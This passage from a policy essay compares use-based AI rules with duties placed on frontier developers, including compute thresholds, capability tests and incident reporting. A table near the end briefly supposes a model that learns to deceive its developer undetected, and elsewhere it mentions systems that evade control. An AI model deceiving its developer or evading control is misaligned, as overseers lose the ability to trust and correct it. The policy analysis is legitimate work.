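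Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that use-based rules can be the heavier burden because they apply to many more people. Under the Texas bill they criticize, an ordinary employer might have had to answer questions about an AI system that even an expert would find hard. They also worry that rules about how a technology should be used rest on the assumption that the world will keep working as it does now, and so prohibit good ideas along with bad ones. A threshold that covers half a dozen companies avoids both problems.

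Others focus on who can fix the problem. Ritchie writes that a government that wants models to resist attempts to get around their safeguards can ask the frontier companies once, or ask the businesses that use their models thousands of times. Only the frontier companies have the means to make models more resistant. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a chapter on British AI policy, adds that developers, unlike their customers, can change a model's training data or teach it to refuse dangerous requests.

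According to the same chapter, lawmakers probably don't have to choose between regulating a technology's makers and regulating its users. Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and doctors must still prescribe it properly. Separate rules apply to aircraft makers, airlines and pilots. Even the comparison with cars supports this, because governments set speed limits and also require seatbelts.

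Britain has moved some way toward regulating the models themselves. Its 2023 policy was to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology. By February 2024 the government accepted that the most capable models might eventually need binding rules, and Labour promised such rules in its manifesto that year. There was still no bill by mid-2026, when Ritchie wrote.

### Frazier's test: is the danger new in kind?

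Three months before the article with Reddie, Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, published *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* in The Regulatory Review. Frazier argues that lawmakers should concentrate new rules on abilities that used to be impossible or that only a few well-resourced groups had. The main examples are designing biological weapons, hacking without human direction and running swarms of autonomous weapons. Frazier treats deepfakes as a more convincing form of old deceptions, which existing law can largely handle "with modest adjustments".

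This is a sensible way to set priorities, and it depends less on model size than a compute threshold does. One of its proposals is supervised access to biological design tools, which could include specialized models far smaller than a frontier chatbot.

But the line between a new danger and an old one is hard to draw. Frazier concedes that reasonable people may disagree about whether AI's ability to infer an illness or a pregnancy that a person never disclosed is a new kind of privacy danger. Deepfakes are just as hard to classify. A convincing fake video of a real person once took a film studio's skill and budget, and now anyone can make one, which seems to meet Frazier's definition of a new danger. The "modest adjustments" have also proved difficult. After seven years of state legislation, the Ossoff video and the bikini edits would still fall outside most deepfake laws.

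### Developer duties combined with use rules

Most of these authors would accept some combination of rules on uses and rules on models. Frazier and Reddie expect any workable system to mix approaches and would keep compute thresholds as a reason to look more closely at a model. Stoica would keep pre-release testing as a baseline. The Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation* proposes a central regulator whose requirements increase with a model's capabilities, because industry-by-industry oversight can't deal with misuse that spans many industries or with systems that evade control.

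A combined law could put duties on any developer that spends heavily on advanced AI or trains a model above a set level of compute or tested capability. The developer would have to test its models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, limit access when a test finds a serious problem, and report incidents. Separate rules would apply to people and businesses that use AI in particular ways, and general law would cover what those rules miss. Winter and Bullock, like Maldonado, would let an agency define which models are covered. They also suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect only after a specified event, such as a model showing a dangerous ability in a test.

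The two halves need a way to share information, because a developer may never learn how people misuse its model and a local prosecutor may never learn what the model can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends a system like those for vaccines and aviation, in which companies must report harmful events and members of the public can choose to. In aviation, for example, pilots and crew can report safety problems to NASA in confidence. If a similar system had existed for AI images in December 2025, a regulator could have seen complaints about Grok accumulate within days, whether or not any statute covered the conduct. Such reports would give lawmakers a better basis than the news for amending a list of prohibited uses, though they don't stop harm themselves.

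Even this design leaves a good deal uncovered.

| Harm | Developer duties | Use rules and general law | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model helps someone hack a hospital | Testing, security, limits on access | Computer crime law | Attacks that the tests didn't anticipate |
| Model learns to deceive its developer | Testing and incident reports | None, since nobody has used it yet | Deception that the developer doesn't notice |
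| Small biology model helps design a virus | None, if it is below every trigger | Weapons law, after the fact | Prevention |
| Someone removes the safeguards from a downloaded model | Testing before release | Whatever law covers the person's next act | Control after release |
| Large company's chatbot puts real women in bikinis | None, if the duties cover only catastrophes | Little in most places | Most of the harm |
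| Scammers abroad clone voices on a phone | None | Wire fraud | The scammers |

The bikini images are the easiest of these problems to fix, because the company is large, known and able to change its product. A legislature could extend developers' duties to cover serious harm to individuals, or extend the EU's safeguards test to clothed sexual images. Either way, it would have to define those images, a drafting problem that earlier laws failed to solve.

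Downloaded and specialized models are much harder to regulate. Lowering the threshold far enough to cover them would also cover thousands of harmless models, and it wouldn't recall copies people already have. Wang and colleagues suggest looking beyond AI to each step between a bad intention and a finished weapon. Someone with a design for a virus still needs biological materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so governments can require suppliers to screen orders and laboratories to hold licenses. These controls work no matter which model produced the design, just as a bank can freeze a suspicious transfer without knowing whether the voice on the phone was real. They may become less effective as AI improves, because a model could find a recipe that uses only unscreened materials.
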